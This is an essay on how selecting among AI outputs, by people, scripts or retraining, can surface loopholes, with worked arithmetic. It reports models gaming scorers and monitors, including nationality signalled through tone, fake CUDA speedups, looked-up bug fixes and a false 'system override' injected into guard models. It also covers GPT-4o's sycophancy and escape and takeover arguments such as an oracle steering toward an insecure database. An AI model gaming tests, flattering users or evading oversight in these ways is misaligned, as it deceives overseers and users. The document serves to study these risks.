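A shop owner who judges plans by reading them can choose one just because it is persuasive. The owner can guard against this by trying plans out and keeping whatever raises the shop's rating. But a plan can raise the rating without anyone understanding how, so the owner can end up adopting a trick that neither they nor the model had in mind.

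### A year of review requests

Suppose the shop emails customers to ask for a review, and only customers who get the email leave one. Every month the owner has the model write four new versions of the email, along with rules for when to send it. The owner tries each version on a quarter of the customers, then keeps the version that brings in the highest average rating without looking at how it works.

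One version waits 30 days before asking, to give customers time to use what they bought. But the shop's software takes customers off the mailing list when they return a product, so this version misses most of the unhappy ones. Nothing available to the model showed that the software does this.

If 80% of customers are happy and give five stars, and the rest give two, the shop's average is 4.4. If three-quarters of the unhappy customers return their purchase within 30 days, the delayed email raises the average to 4.82. Better packaging that halved the number of unhappy customers would raise the average from 4.4 to only 4.7. The owner therefore keeps the delay, although it makes no customer happier.

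An owner who chose by reading the four versions might not spot the problem either, because a 30-day wait sounds considerate, but the trick would have no advantage over the other versions. If one version in 100 contains a trick of this kind, and tricks always win the monthly comparison, an owner who goes by the rating has a 38% chance of adopting at least one within a year. For an owner who chooses by reading, the chance is 11% if their taste in emails has nothing to do with the tricks.

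Choosing by the rating also keeps the trick in place, because any later version that drops the delay reaches the unhappy customers again and scores worse. An owner who chooses by reading might drop the delay the next month without noticing.

### Approval and outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action that maximizes

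immediate reward + expected later rewards.

The Google DeepMind researchers replaced the second term:

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be. The overseer can take as long as they like to make the estimate, but must not use the action's actual consequences. A model trained on approval can still learn long plans, but training only encourages steps that looked useful to the overseer in advance. The overseer doesn't have to detect tricks, because the model gets no extra reward if a trick works later.

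In one experiment, a Gemini model reviewed invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, but their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first rewrote each application to leave out the nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and the monitor almost never penalized this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

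In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. After ordinary training, it wrote correct but very easy tests, and code that passed them but failed the researchers' own tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

The researchers then tried a version of MONA in which the approval score depended on outcomes. They had a fixed model make a decision from each rewritten loan application and used the result as the score, instead of asking whether the rewrite looked useful. The model being trained again learned to signal nationality through tone. The shop owner's monthly test has the same weakness, because it rewards an email for its effect on the rating, whatever causes that effect.

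MONA changes a model through training, while the owner only chooses among a model's answers, so the experiments apply to the human loop only by analogy. The method's limits apply too. Approval gives no protection when a single bad step looks good, such as a flattering answer. It also rules out good ideas that nobody could have recognized beforehand. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Selecting on results is safe in Go because winning is the whole purpose of the game, whereas the shop's rating is only a sign of what the owner wants.

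### Cases where people choose

There is little direct evidence about people. The closest studies either use a script to make choices that a person could make, or report what companies submitted but not how they chose it.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines how social scientists use language models to label texts, for example by political ideology. The labels depend on which model the researcher picks and how they word the prompt. A researcher who wants a publishable result can keep changing the model or prompt until the result is statistically significant, which usually means a p-value below 0.05.

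The study replicated 37 labeling tasks from published research with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. A script then tested 2,361 hypotheses in 1.4 million regressions, about 590 per hypothesis. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the correct labels showed no significant effect, at least one setup produced a false one. Where there was a real effect, at least one setup hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

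These figures measure how often cheating could succeed, since no one in the study was trying to cheat. They are not very surprising, because if every setup had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, 57 setups would be enough to reach 94.4%. Real setups share many of their errors, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows that the researcher doesn't need to know which wording biases the labels, or why. A reader who sees only the final setup can hardly tell the result from an honest one.

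Even with the best models, an honest researcher who picks one reasonable setup would reach a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in this risk, so careful prompting would not have helped much.

Companies have had a similar opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 by Google. People at the companies decided what to publish. The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much any company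 gained.

They did test the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, luck would separate two identical copies by about 12 points on average, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high because of the winner's curse. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

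The paper is less clear about larger numbers of versions. It puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulation or on the researchers' motives.

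Selection can also favor a model that really is better at the test but at little else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. A company that keeps whichever version the voters prefer can therefore end up with a model specialized in pleasing those voters, even if it didn't intend to build one.

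### Code that gets worse as it improves

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, studied requests that programmers make every day. They started with 10 short programs that they had checked for security flaws, and asked GPT-4o to improve each one 10 times in a row. Doing this with four kinds of request produced 400 programs. The loop followed a fixed procedure with no human intervention between rounds, and each answer became the next starting point whether it was better or worse.

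| What the requests asked for | Security flaws found | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| More speed or less memory use | 124 | 37 |
| Improvement of no particular kind | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

The programs averaged 2.1 flaws after the first round and 6.2 in the last three. Critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Some of the increase may have come from the programs becoming more complex, since complexity and flaws rose together.

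In one example, the researchers repeatedly asked the AI to speed up a function that manages memory. The first revision removed the checks that stop a program from writing outside its allotted memory. The third reused memory unsafely, and by the tenth the function was full of intricate code that risked overflows. Each change was a reasonable response to the request, because safety checks take time.

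Nobody chose between versions in this experiment, so it shows how the code changes through the model's revisions alone. A programmer who timed each version and kept the fastest would probably end up with insecure code sooner, while one who checked for security flaws could reject the first revision. Shukla and colleagues expect human review to help but didn't test it. Even when they asked the model to improve security, it did so in only 27% of rounds. The experiment used GPT-4o, which is now old, and current models may remove fewer safety checks.

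### What more rounds can reach

Automated loops try far more candidates than a person could, so they show the kinds of loopholes a patient human might eventually find. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models rewrite computer programs. A script scores every program, and the best ones are the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and equaled it for 36.

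The same loop also exploited errors in the scoring, which the mathematicians call a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, some problems require a function that is never negative, but a script can check only finitely many points. A function that dips below zero between those points doesn't solve the problem, yet it can score higher than one that follows the rule. The loop keeps such functions because of their scores, whether or not anyone intends it to.

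In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to question a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The model sometimes began its reply by writing out the function when asked whether it was periodic. The best programs came to specialize in questions that caused this mistake. The mathematicians then limited the replies to yes or no, which stopped the leak, but many of the answers were wrong.

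The clearest record of a search reaching a loophole comes from a logic puzzle. Three doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and three guards answer questions according to different rules about lying. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always locate the $110. But the guards were played by cheap language models that misinterpreted such convoluted questions, so the perfect strategy earned $83 on average, only $13 more than opening a door at random. Over later rounds, the questions changed as follows.

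| What the program told or asked the guard | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| The logically correct question | $83 |
| The same question in other words | $93 to $94 |
| A request for an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
| A request to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| A false report of a system error, with an order to act as the truthful guard | $103 |
| A false "system override" that suspends the guard's rules | $110 |

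The winnings rose a little at each of these steps, so hill-climbing could follow them from an honest solution to a fraudulent one. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the program had solved the puzzle perfectly. The model cheated deliberately. Once honest rewordings stopped helping, it proposed in its notes to attack the guards' instructions. A non-searching oracle would not plan such an attack, but a person who kept the best of several rewordings each time might follow much the same path.

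A company can also miss a loophole in its own results. Sakana AI's report *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system for speeding up small programs for graphics chips. In each round, a script showed language models up to five earlier programs, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for four new ones. It then checked whether the new programs gave correct results and timed them. The report described programs at least as fast as the standard versions for 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of more than 50 times on a few.

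Four days later, after outside analysts had failed to confirm the speedups, the company withdrew part of this account. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), it said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana had used, lists a similar trick, in which a program that does nothing can pass if the evaluation code reads its output from memory that already holds the right answer.

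Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reports fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. A program can easily get that much faster by skipping the work, while most genuine improvements were below a factor of two. A single fake will therefore outrank any number of genuine improvements. The size of the speedups should have been a warning, though a team hoping for large speedups has little incentive to question one.

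Side effects can grow in the same way even when the test has no flaw. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues studied a model that rewrites its earlier social media posts to attract more engagement. The posts became more toxic as they became more engaging. The engagement was real, but the score left out toxicity, which most people running the account would care about.

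### Loopholes in 2026

Tests with loopholes remain common. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents. Given only the task description, leading models could exploit the scoring of 323 tasks, or 16%.

An agent may exploit a loophole on its first attempt, without repeated asking. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit by Cursor, which sells AI coding tools. The audit used a benchmark of real software bugs that programmers had already fixed. In 63% of its successful attempts, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to the old fixes, the model's scores dropped sharply.

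Researchers who optimize programs for graphics chips now select them by both measured results and approval. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applies this to Sakana's archive of about 30,000 programs. For each of 59 problems, a review procedure examines the fastest program that passed the tests, and if it classifies that program as gaming, it moves on to the next fastest. This removes the tricks that the review can recognize. But each rejection sends another program to review, so a long enough list of programs that game the tests will eventually include one that also passes the review.

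### What a loophole needs

The model has to be able to produce the plan. If the plan is rare, the n-times-p bound limits how often picking can select it. A plan too rare to find this way has to be reached through small steps, each scoring at least as well as the one before. Suppose offering discounts for reviews annoyed customers and lowered a shop's rating. An owner who always kept the best version would reject that step and never reach buying five-star reviews, though they could still skip the step by asking for something bolder.

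The test also has to reward the plan. If the shop asked every customer for a review, including those who had returned their purchase, the 30-day wait would gain nothing. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scoring script that rounds its numbers with a slower, exact one that leaves less room for false solutions. Another option is to keep part of the test secret. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures cheating by scoring code on real tasks that the agent never sees. But a secret test loses its value if the person running the loop repeatedly uses it to choose which version to keep, because they are then selecting on that test too.

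Finally, the person choosing must either miss the loophole or not mind it. Reading the winning plan carefully helps people notice loopholes. The owner, for example, could ask how the email raised the rating and check whether fewer customers were complaining. But careful reading won't stop a researcher who wants a significant result or a company that wants a high rank, since they may already understand the loophole.

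In those cases, other people need to see the options that lost. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try. A reader who learns that one setup out of 20 gave a significant result can work out that chance alone would produce about one such result.

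## What happens when millions of people choose at once?

A shop owner who reads one plan a minute would need about 1,900 years to read a billion of them, while ChatGPT's users receive that many answers in less than a day. In 2025, United Nations University put ChatGPT's traffic at over 2.5 billion messages a day, and the number of users has grown since then. OpenAI put weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, December 3, 2026).

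At that rate, an answer with a probability of one in a billion appears two or three times a day. It is a 30-bit result, close to the 33 or 34 bits that an employer could get by testing everyone on Earth. But nobody compares the billion answers and keeps the best. The answers respond to different requests, and each usually goes to one person who never sees the others. The rare ones come from luck rather than optimization, unless something picks them out and gives them more influence than the rest. Users can do this by sharing answers, and companies by training new models on what users chose.

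### Rare answers that nobody selects

A harmful answer can do damage even if nobody selected it. If each answer has probability p of being bad, a person who picks among n answers has at most an n times p chance of choosing a bad one. When n counts all the answers a service gives, the same product is the average number of bad ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and fails once in a million, which produces one harmful answer a day on average.

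The same researchers gave five small safety-trained models each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

A program judged the answers, and with so many draws even rare errors matter. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once. But the program flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so such errors can't explain most of Llama's 74% unless Llama's harmless answers were much easier to misjudge than Olmo's.

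Companies can't ask every possible question 10,000 times before releasing a model, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the largest risks from a small test. It starts with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behavior. This probability can be one in 10,000 even if the model has refused the request every time someone tried it. Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

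Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. The researchers assume that for large n it follows a power law,

−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ,

and they estimate C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10⁶, and one request in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the power law implies that it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in n. The worst request in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

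Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than being too high.

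The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was only a factor of 1.5.

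The method has also never been tested in a real deployment. The experiments extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to a day of ChatGPT traffic requires more than six. They also relied on the assumption that users would send the same kinds of request as the testers, but people who want forbidden information change their approach when it fails.

OpenAI now uses real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counted the misbehavior. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on using the web browser as a calculator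 while presenting this as a search, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, though they did better for most of the behaviors whose rates changed substantially. Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion.

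### What people pass on

Sharing is selection because it changes how many people see an answer. Suppose that one answer in a million is of a striking kind, that users are 100 times as likely to post it as an ordinary answer, and that each such post gets 100 times as many views as an ordinary post. These answers then get about 1% of the views. Posting and viewing together add 13 bits, although no one looked at more than a few answers.

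Nobody has measured these factors well, because researchers rarely see the outputs people didn't share. *Civiverse* (2024) counts more than 6.5 million AI images that users posted on the website CivitAI in about six months. The data do not include the many more images that users generated but did not post.

Shared chats differ from ordinary ones. For *ShareChat* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues collected 142,808 conversations that people had made public through links. These averaged 4.6 turns, compared with 1.6 in WildChat, a collection from a free service that logged chats with its users' consent. A moderation program flagged 2.9% of the user messages in the shared chats and 6.05% in WildChat. People may prefer to share long, presentable conversations, but the collections also come from different services and years, which may explain some of the differences.

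Elsewhere, people share the opposite kind of chat. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) uses screenshots that people posted of their conversations with companion chatbots, and warns that these over-represent extreme exchanges. Which chats people share seems to depend on the audience.

There is better data on what spreads after someone posts it. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied more than 150,000 posts on X with images or videos that volunteer fact-checkers had marked as misleading. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of image posts as among all image posts, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. Their popularity came mostly from likes, with relatively few reposts and replies. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) also found that AI-generated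 posts were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts, although they were less believable.

A factor of 1.56 is only 0.6 bits, but it compares AI images with other images. Selection among AI images is stronger, since reaching the top 1% by popularity takes 6.6 bits of selection. It favors images people like to look at, which evidently don't have to be accurate.

People can also share the request itself. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes users whose chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, developed elaborate personas. Some of these users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, and moved the personas to other companies' models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that users also pasted AI-written replies to one another, which let their chatbots converse. A seed changes the base distribution for everyone who uses it, so a persona that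 almost never appears in ordinary chats could appear on the first try. Both accounts draw on what users posted, so they don't establish how many people were involved.

### When the picks become training data

A published answer may end up in a later model's training data. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, became famous enough that *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) could invoke it in newer models from several companies with the words "You are Sydney". An answer doesn't have to spread widely to end up there. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how academics invented an eye disease in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers, and how chatbots then presented it to users as real.

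This selection is easy to see in image generators. Midjourney users request a larger version of the picture they like best out of four. The image collection JourneyDB contains only those enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the pictures users chose.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads if it continues. In each round, the model produces K answers to choose from, and a user picks one with probability proportional to a score for how much people like it. A new model then learns from the picks. They prove that

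new average score ≥ old average score + (K−1)/K × variance of scores / highest possible score.

The average therefore rises as long as the model's answers differ in score. It approaches the highest score the original model could reach, and the variance shrinks to zero, so every answer ends up about equally popular. Developers don't need to be told what users like, because the picks already reflect this. The proof covers any preference, including a preference for flattery over accuracy.

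The result assumes that all users share one unchanging score with an upper limit, and that each new model reproduces the distribution of picks perfectly and trains on nothing else. In practice, users disagree with one another, and developers mix in other data.

Under the strict conditions, the n-times-p bound stops protecting anyone because it depends on p for the model the user is asking, and retraining can change p. One round of retraining can multiply the probability of an answer by up to K, so after t rounds p may be as much as Kᵗ times the value the company originally measured. The bound still holds for the new model, but the old test gives little information about the new p.

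Suppose everyone who asks for shop plans picks the best of four, and the gaming plan wins whenever it appears. If the model learns to reproduce those picks, choosing the best of four of its new answers gives the same distribution as choosing the best of 16 from the original model. The model's first answer changes as follows.

| Rounds of retraining | The first answer is like the original model's | Chance that it is a gaming plan |
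|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single answer | 0.1% |
| 1 | Best of 4 | 0.4% |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 1.6% |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 6.2% |
| 4 | Best of 256 | 23% |
| 5 | Best of 1,024 | 64% |

No user reads more than four plans, yet after five rounds an owner who accepts the first answer faces the same risk as someone who picked once from 1,024 plans. A long conversation can raise the risk just as fast, but only for the person in that conversation.

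Mixing in enough of the original data restores a limit. If picks make up a share s of the training data and s is less than 1/K, the analysis by Ferbach and colleagues implies that no answer ever becomes more than

(1−s) / (1−sK)

times as likely as it was originally. With four options and a tenth of the data from picks, the limit is 1.5 times, however many rounds follow. Once picks reach a quarter of the data, this guarantee disappears.

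The researchers also retrained an image model on its own pictures of ten kinds of object, with a program choosing in place of the users. When the program favored airplanes, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. They then had the program favor any picture it could classify confidently, whatever object it showed. Some kinds still crowded out others, presumably because they were easier to recognize. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even and the scores still improved. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data is not enough when some of the picks come from people trying to sabotage the model.

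### The GPT-4o update

User feedback can also enter training as a reward, as it did in an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing the update to ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the previous version three days later because the new one was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

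OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

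Users' preferences also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

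The same bias could therefore pass both checks. If people prefer agreeable answers, their ratings push the model toward agreement, and the changed model then looks better in a trial with similar people. This could happen without anyone wanting a model that flatters. Each user judged a few answers, and the company applied the combined result to everyone.

How much the ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new reward, which would have isolated its effect. The model also learned from rewards, whereas Ferbach and colleagues analyze models that imitate the answers users pick. The two processes are mathematically close, though. As the number of options per choice grows, the result of t rounds of retraining on picks approaches that of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. This penalty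 keeps a model near its starting point, and each further round is like weakening it.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' concerns block a release even when users like the new model.

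## Does the human loop bring back the danger blamed on search?

People who blame search for the danger of advanced AI worry about something worse than fake reviews and flattering chatbots, such as a plan that reaches its goal by seizing resources that humans need to live. Designers who leave search out of an AI hope that such plans won't be found. But a person who searches by hand might still find one and carry it out.

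### The paperclip story

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac tells a story about an AI that only predicts text. It has better intuition than any human who ever lived, but it has no memory or goals, and each answer contains at most about ten seconds' worth of coherent human thought. Its builder knows the arguments about AI risk and counts on these limits to keep the system safe.

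The builder wants paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The builder asks "whats a better way?", and the model writes the script described earlier, which would query the model for ideas and run code for each one. The builder reads the script, realizes it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and buys the paperclips online instead.

Veedrac then imagines the other choice. The script might crash, or place a lot of orders and do no lasting harm. Or one copy of the model might propose a task to fix the poor coordination among the copies. Later copies then write programs that improve on the script, spread to other computers on the network, record their results in a database and shut down the less organized branches. Together they pursue paperclips ruthlessly, although the underlying model still has no goals.

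The script could not do any of this as printed. It calls the model by a made-up file name, as Veedrac notes. It also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the model would receive requests to write code with the idea left blank. A person would have to correct both mistakes, which takes a minute.

The builder does almost no selecting. If the script would have been a one-in-a-million reply to the first question, it represents about 20 bits of optimization. Choosing between two answers can account for at most one of those bits, and the rest came from asking a different question.

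*Tools want to become agents* gives a general reason to expect such a reply. Suppose someone asks an AI tool for the best plan they can carry out with their resources. Those resources include money, energy and the AI itself, which may be the most useful of them. A plan that uses the AI can therefore be better than the plans that don't.

### The argument step by step

Combined with arguments by other writers, the story suggests the following case.

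1. A model with no goals can write a plan that would be dangerous to carry out.
2. For some very hard goals, most of the plans that would work are dangerous.
3. A user who keeps asking for something better can obtain a plan that would achieve such a goal.
4. The user carries out the plan, because they either miss the danger or accept it.
5. The human loop can therefore cause the harm that people feared from an AI that searches.

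The builder breaks this chain by refusing to run the script. Veedrac accepts that refusing is easier when no agent is involved, but argues that a model with great skill at general tasks keeps making dangerous options available. If the builder forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests using another one. When asked only for advice on running a paperclip factory, it helps invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if given the wrong instructions.

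One reader complained that Veedrac started from an intuition about optimization and presented a set of metaphors as an argument. This is a fair criticism of the imagined disaster. Veedrac says that some copy notices what is missing each time, but never explains how a chain of ten-second thoughts becomes a well-organized program. The numbered argument doesn't depend on that step, because a plan can be dangerous without creating an agent.

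Another reader pointed out that most highly optimized answers are harmless. For example, a measurement of a piece of wood, accurate to the width of an atom, is still just a number. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because the question leaves little freedom in how to answer it. A request for a way to get paperclips allows anything a person or a computer can do. The worry therefore applies much more to people searching among plans than to people searching among measurements or chess moves.

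### Dangerous plans, whoever finds them

Rob Bensinger defends the second step in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as building a fast computer simulation of a human brain. He expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because the goal requires powerful new technology and a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes anyone who might interfere. This reasoning doesn't depend on who or what wrote the plan.

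A little arithmetic shows what the point means for the human loop. Let d be the probability that a single answer would achieve the goal dangerously, and s the probability that it would achieve the goal safely. If a user keeps asking until a plan would work, that plan is dangerous with probability

d / (d + s).

If nine out of ten workable plans are dangerous, the user ends up with a dangerous one 90% of the time, and so does a program that draws from the same model. The rarity of workable plans affects only how long the search takes.

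Reviewing the plans improves these odds. If the user catches a share r of the dangerous plans and keeps asking, the plan they finally accept is dangerous with probability

d(1−r) / (d(1−r) + s).

A reviewer who catches 90% of the dangerous plans lowers the risk from 90% to 47%, and one who catches 99% lowers it to 8%. With so many dangerous plans in the mix, a reviewer has to be nearly perfect to provide much protection.

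The real mix is uncertain. Bensinger's random plan is drawn from everything anyone could write, whereas a language model's plans resemble those people do write, and people rarely start an ambitious project by getting rid of everyone else. Bensinger doubts this resemblance would last in a model able to invent technology far beyond human ability. He thinks such a model would imitate people by some alien method, and its plans would be more like random ones. In 2023 he also thought it unclear whether models like GPT could become that capable. For goals people already achieve, such as raising a shop's rating, human plans are probably a better guide than random ones.

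Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the danger of superintelligence lies in the power it would give people. It would make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not a rogue AI escaped control. This danger can arise even if the user overlooks nothing. If millions of people can obtain a dangerous plan, a few of them may want to carry it out.

### Rare futures and small nudges

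John Wentworth, who described the quality ceiling on selection, has argued that imitating people can supply only a limited number of bits of optimization. He examined the idea of asking a text predictor for the work that AI safety researchers will publish years from now. One problem is that a good predictor might predict that AI will have taken over by then, in which case it would write whatever that AI would publish while posing as a researcher.

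The user could instead ask for research from a future in which humanity survives. If the model assigns survival a probability of 1 in 32, asking for such a future takes 5 bits of optimization, and many of those futures may be fairly ordinary. If the probability is one in a million, it takes about 20 bits, and most of the surviving futures are strange, perhaps because a nuclear war or an asteroid stopped AI development first. Hardly any of them contain researchers publishing a solution.

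The difference comes from conditioning on a rare event. If the asteroid has a probability of one in 10 million, it accounts for about one in 300,000 of the surviving futures in the 5-bit case, but a tenth of them in the 20-bit case. A user who accepts only plans that seem to solve a very hard problem is also conditioning on a rare event. If one answer in a billion is a real solution and one in a million merely looks like one, 99.9% of the plans that pass are fakes.

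Wentworth still thought this was the best simple idea available to someone who had to act at once. He advised asking for work from the near future first and reading each result before going further, which is a human loop.

A commenter replied that a world can be rare without being heavily optimized. Suppose a user asks about a future with a particular pattern of rain and sun over 20 days. If rain and sun are equally likely, that future has a probability of about one in a million, but the model can describe it without any special skill. The commenter suggested choosing ordinary-looking weather that keeps certain voters at home, so that politicians who favor strict AI regulation win and a takeover becomes less likely in the imagined future. The commenter conceded that the model might infer from the pattern that an AI was controlling the weather.

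A large number of bits can be harmless, but Gwern has argued that a single bit can be dangerous when many of the ordinary options are unsafe. Gwern's example is an oracle that secretly aims to escape and can make only one two-way choice without anyone noticing. A user asks it for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan needs a database. Two respectable databases would work, but one has insecure default settings that would let the oracle out. The oracle recommends the insecure one every time and gives sound technical reasons, so the user approves.

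Another commenter objected that this takes more than one bit, because the oracle also has to choose which detail of the plan to influence. If the plan has 1,000 details, that choice adds about 10 bits. But Gwern is right that the starting risk matters. One bit can at most double a probability, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into two in a million but a 40% risk into 80%. A non-searching oracle doesn't aim to escape, but the user could supply the same bit by preferring whichever database is easier to set up, which is often one that doesn't require a password.

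### Keeping a person in charge

Karnofsky's case for the map program relied on the user's review. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get the driver to take any particular route. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* includes an exchange about an AI that tries to affect its reader. The AI is asked to get rid of a disease, and it meets that goal by writing a report so frightening that the patient dies of the reaction. The reply is that a tool would work out its answer and its presentation separately, so it would never choose the wording for its effect on the patient.

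*Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) proposes that AI safety researchers supply all the goals and use base models only to continue text. They would work in tools such as Loom and cut off branches of text that don't lead to anything useful. A base model predicts each next word as accurately as it can, even when a less accurate prediction would steer the text toward a particular outcome. Kees and janus therefore describe the human as "the only one steering".

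They don't extend this reassurance to oracles. A good oracle has to stay on task, reason coherently for a long time and keep track of the real world. An agent needs the same abilities, so they regard research on better oracles as similarly risky. They also admit that much of the evidence for their method is anecdotal.

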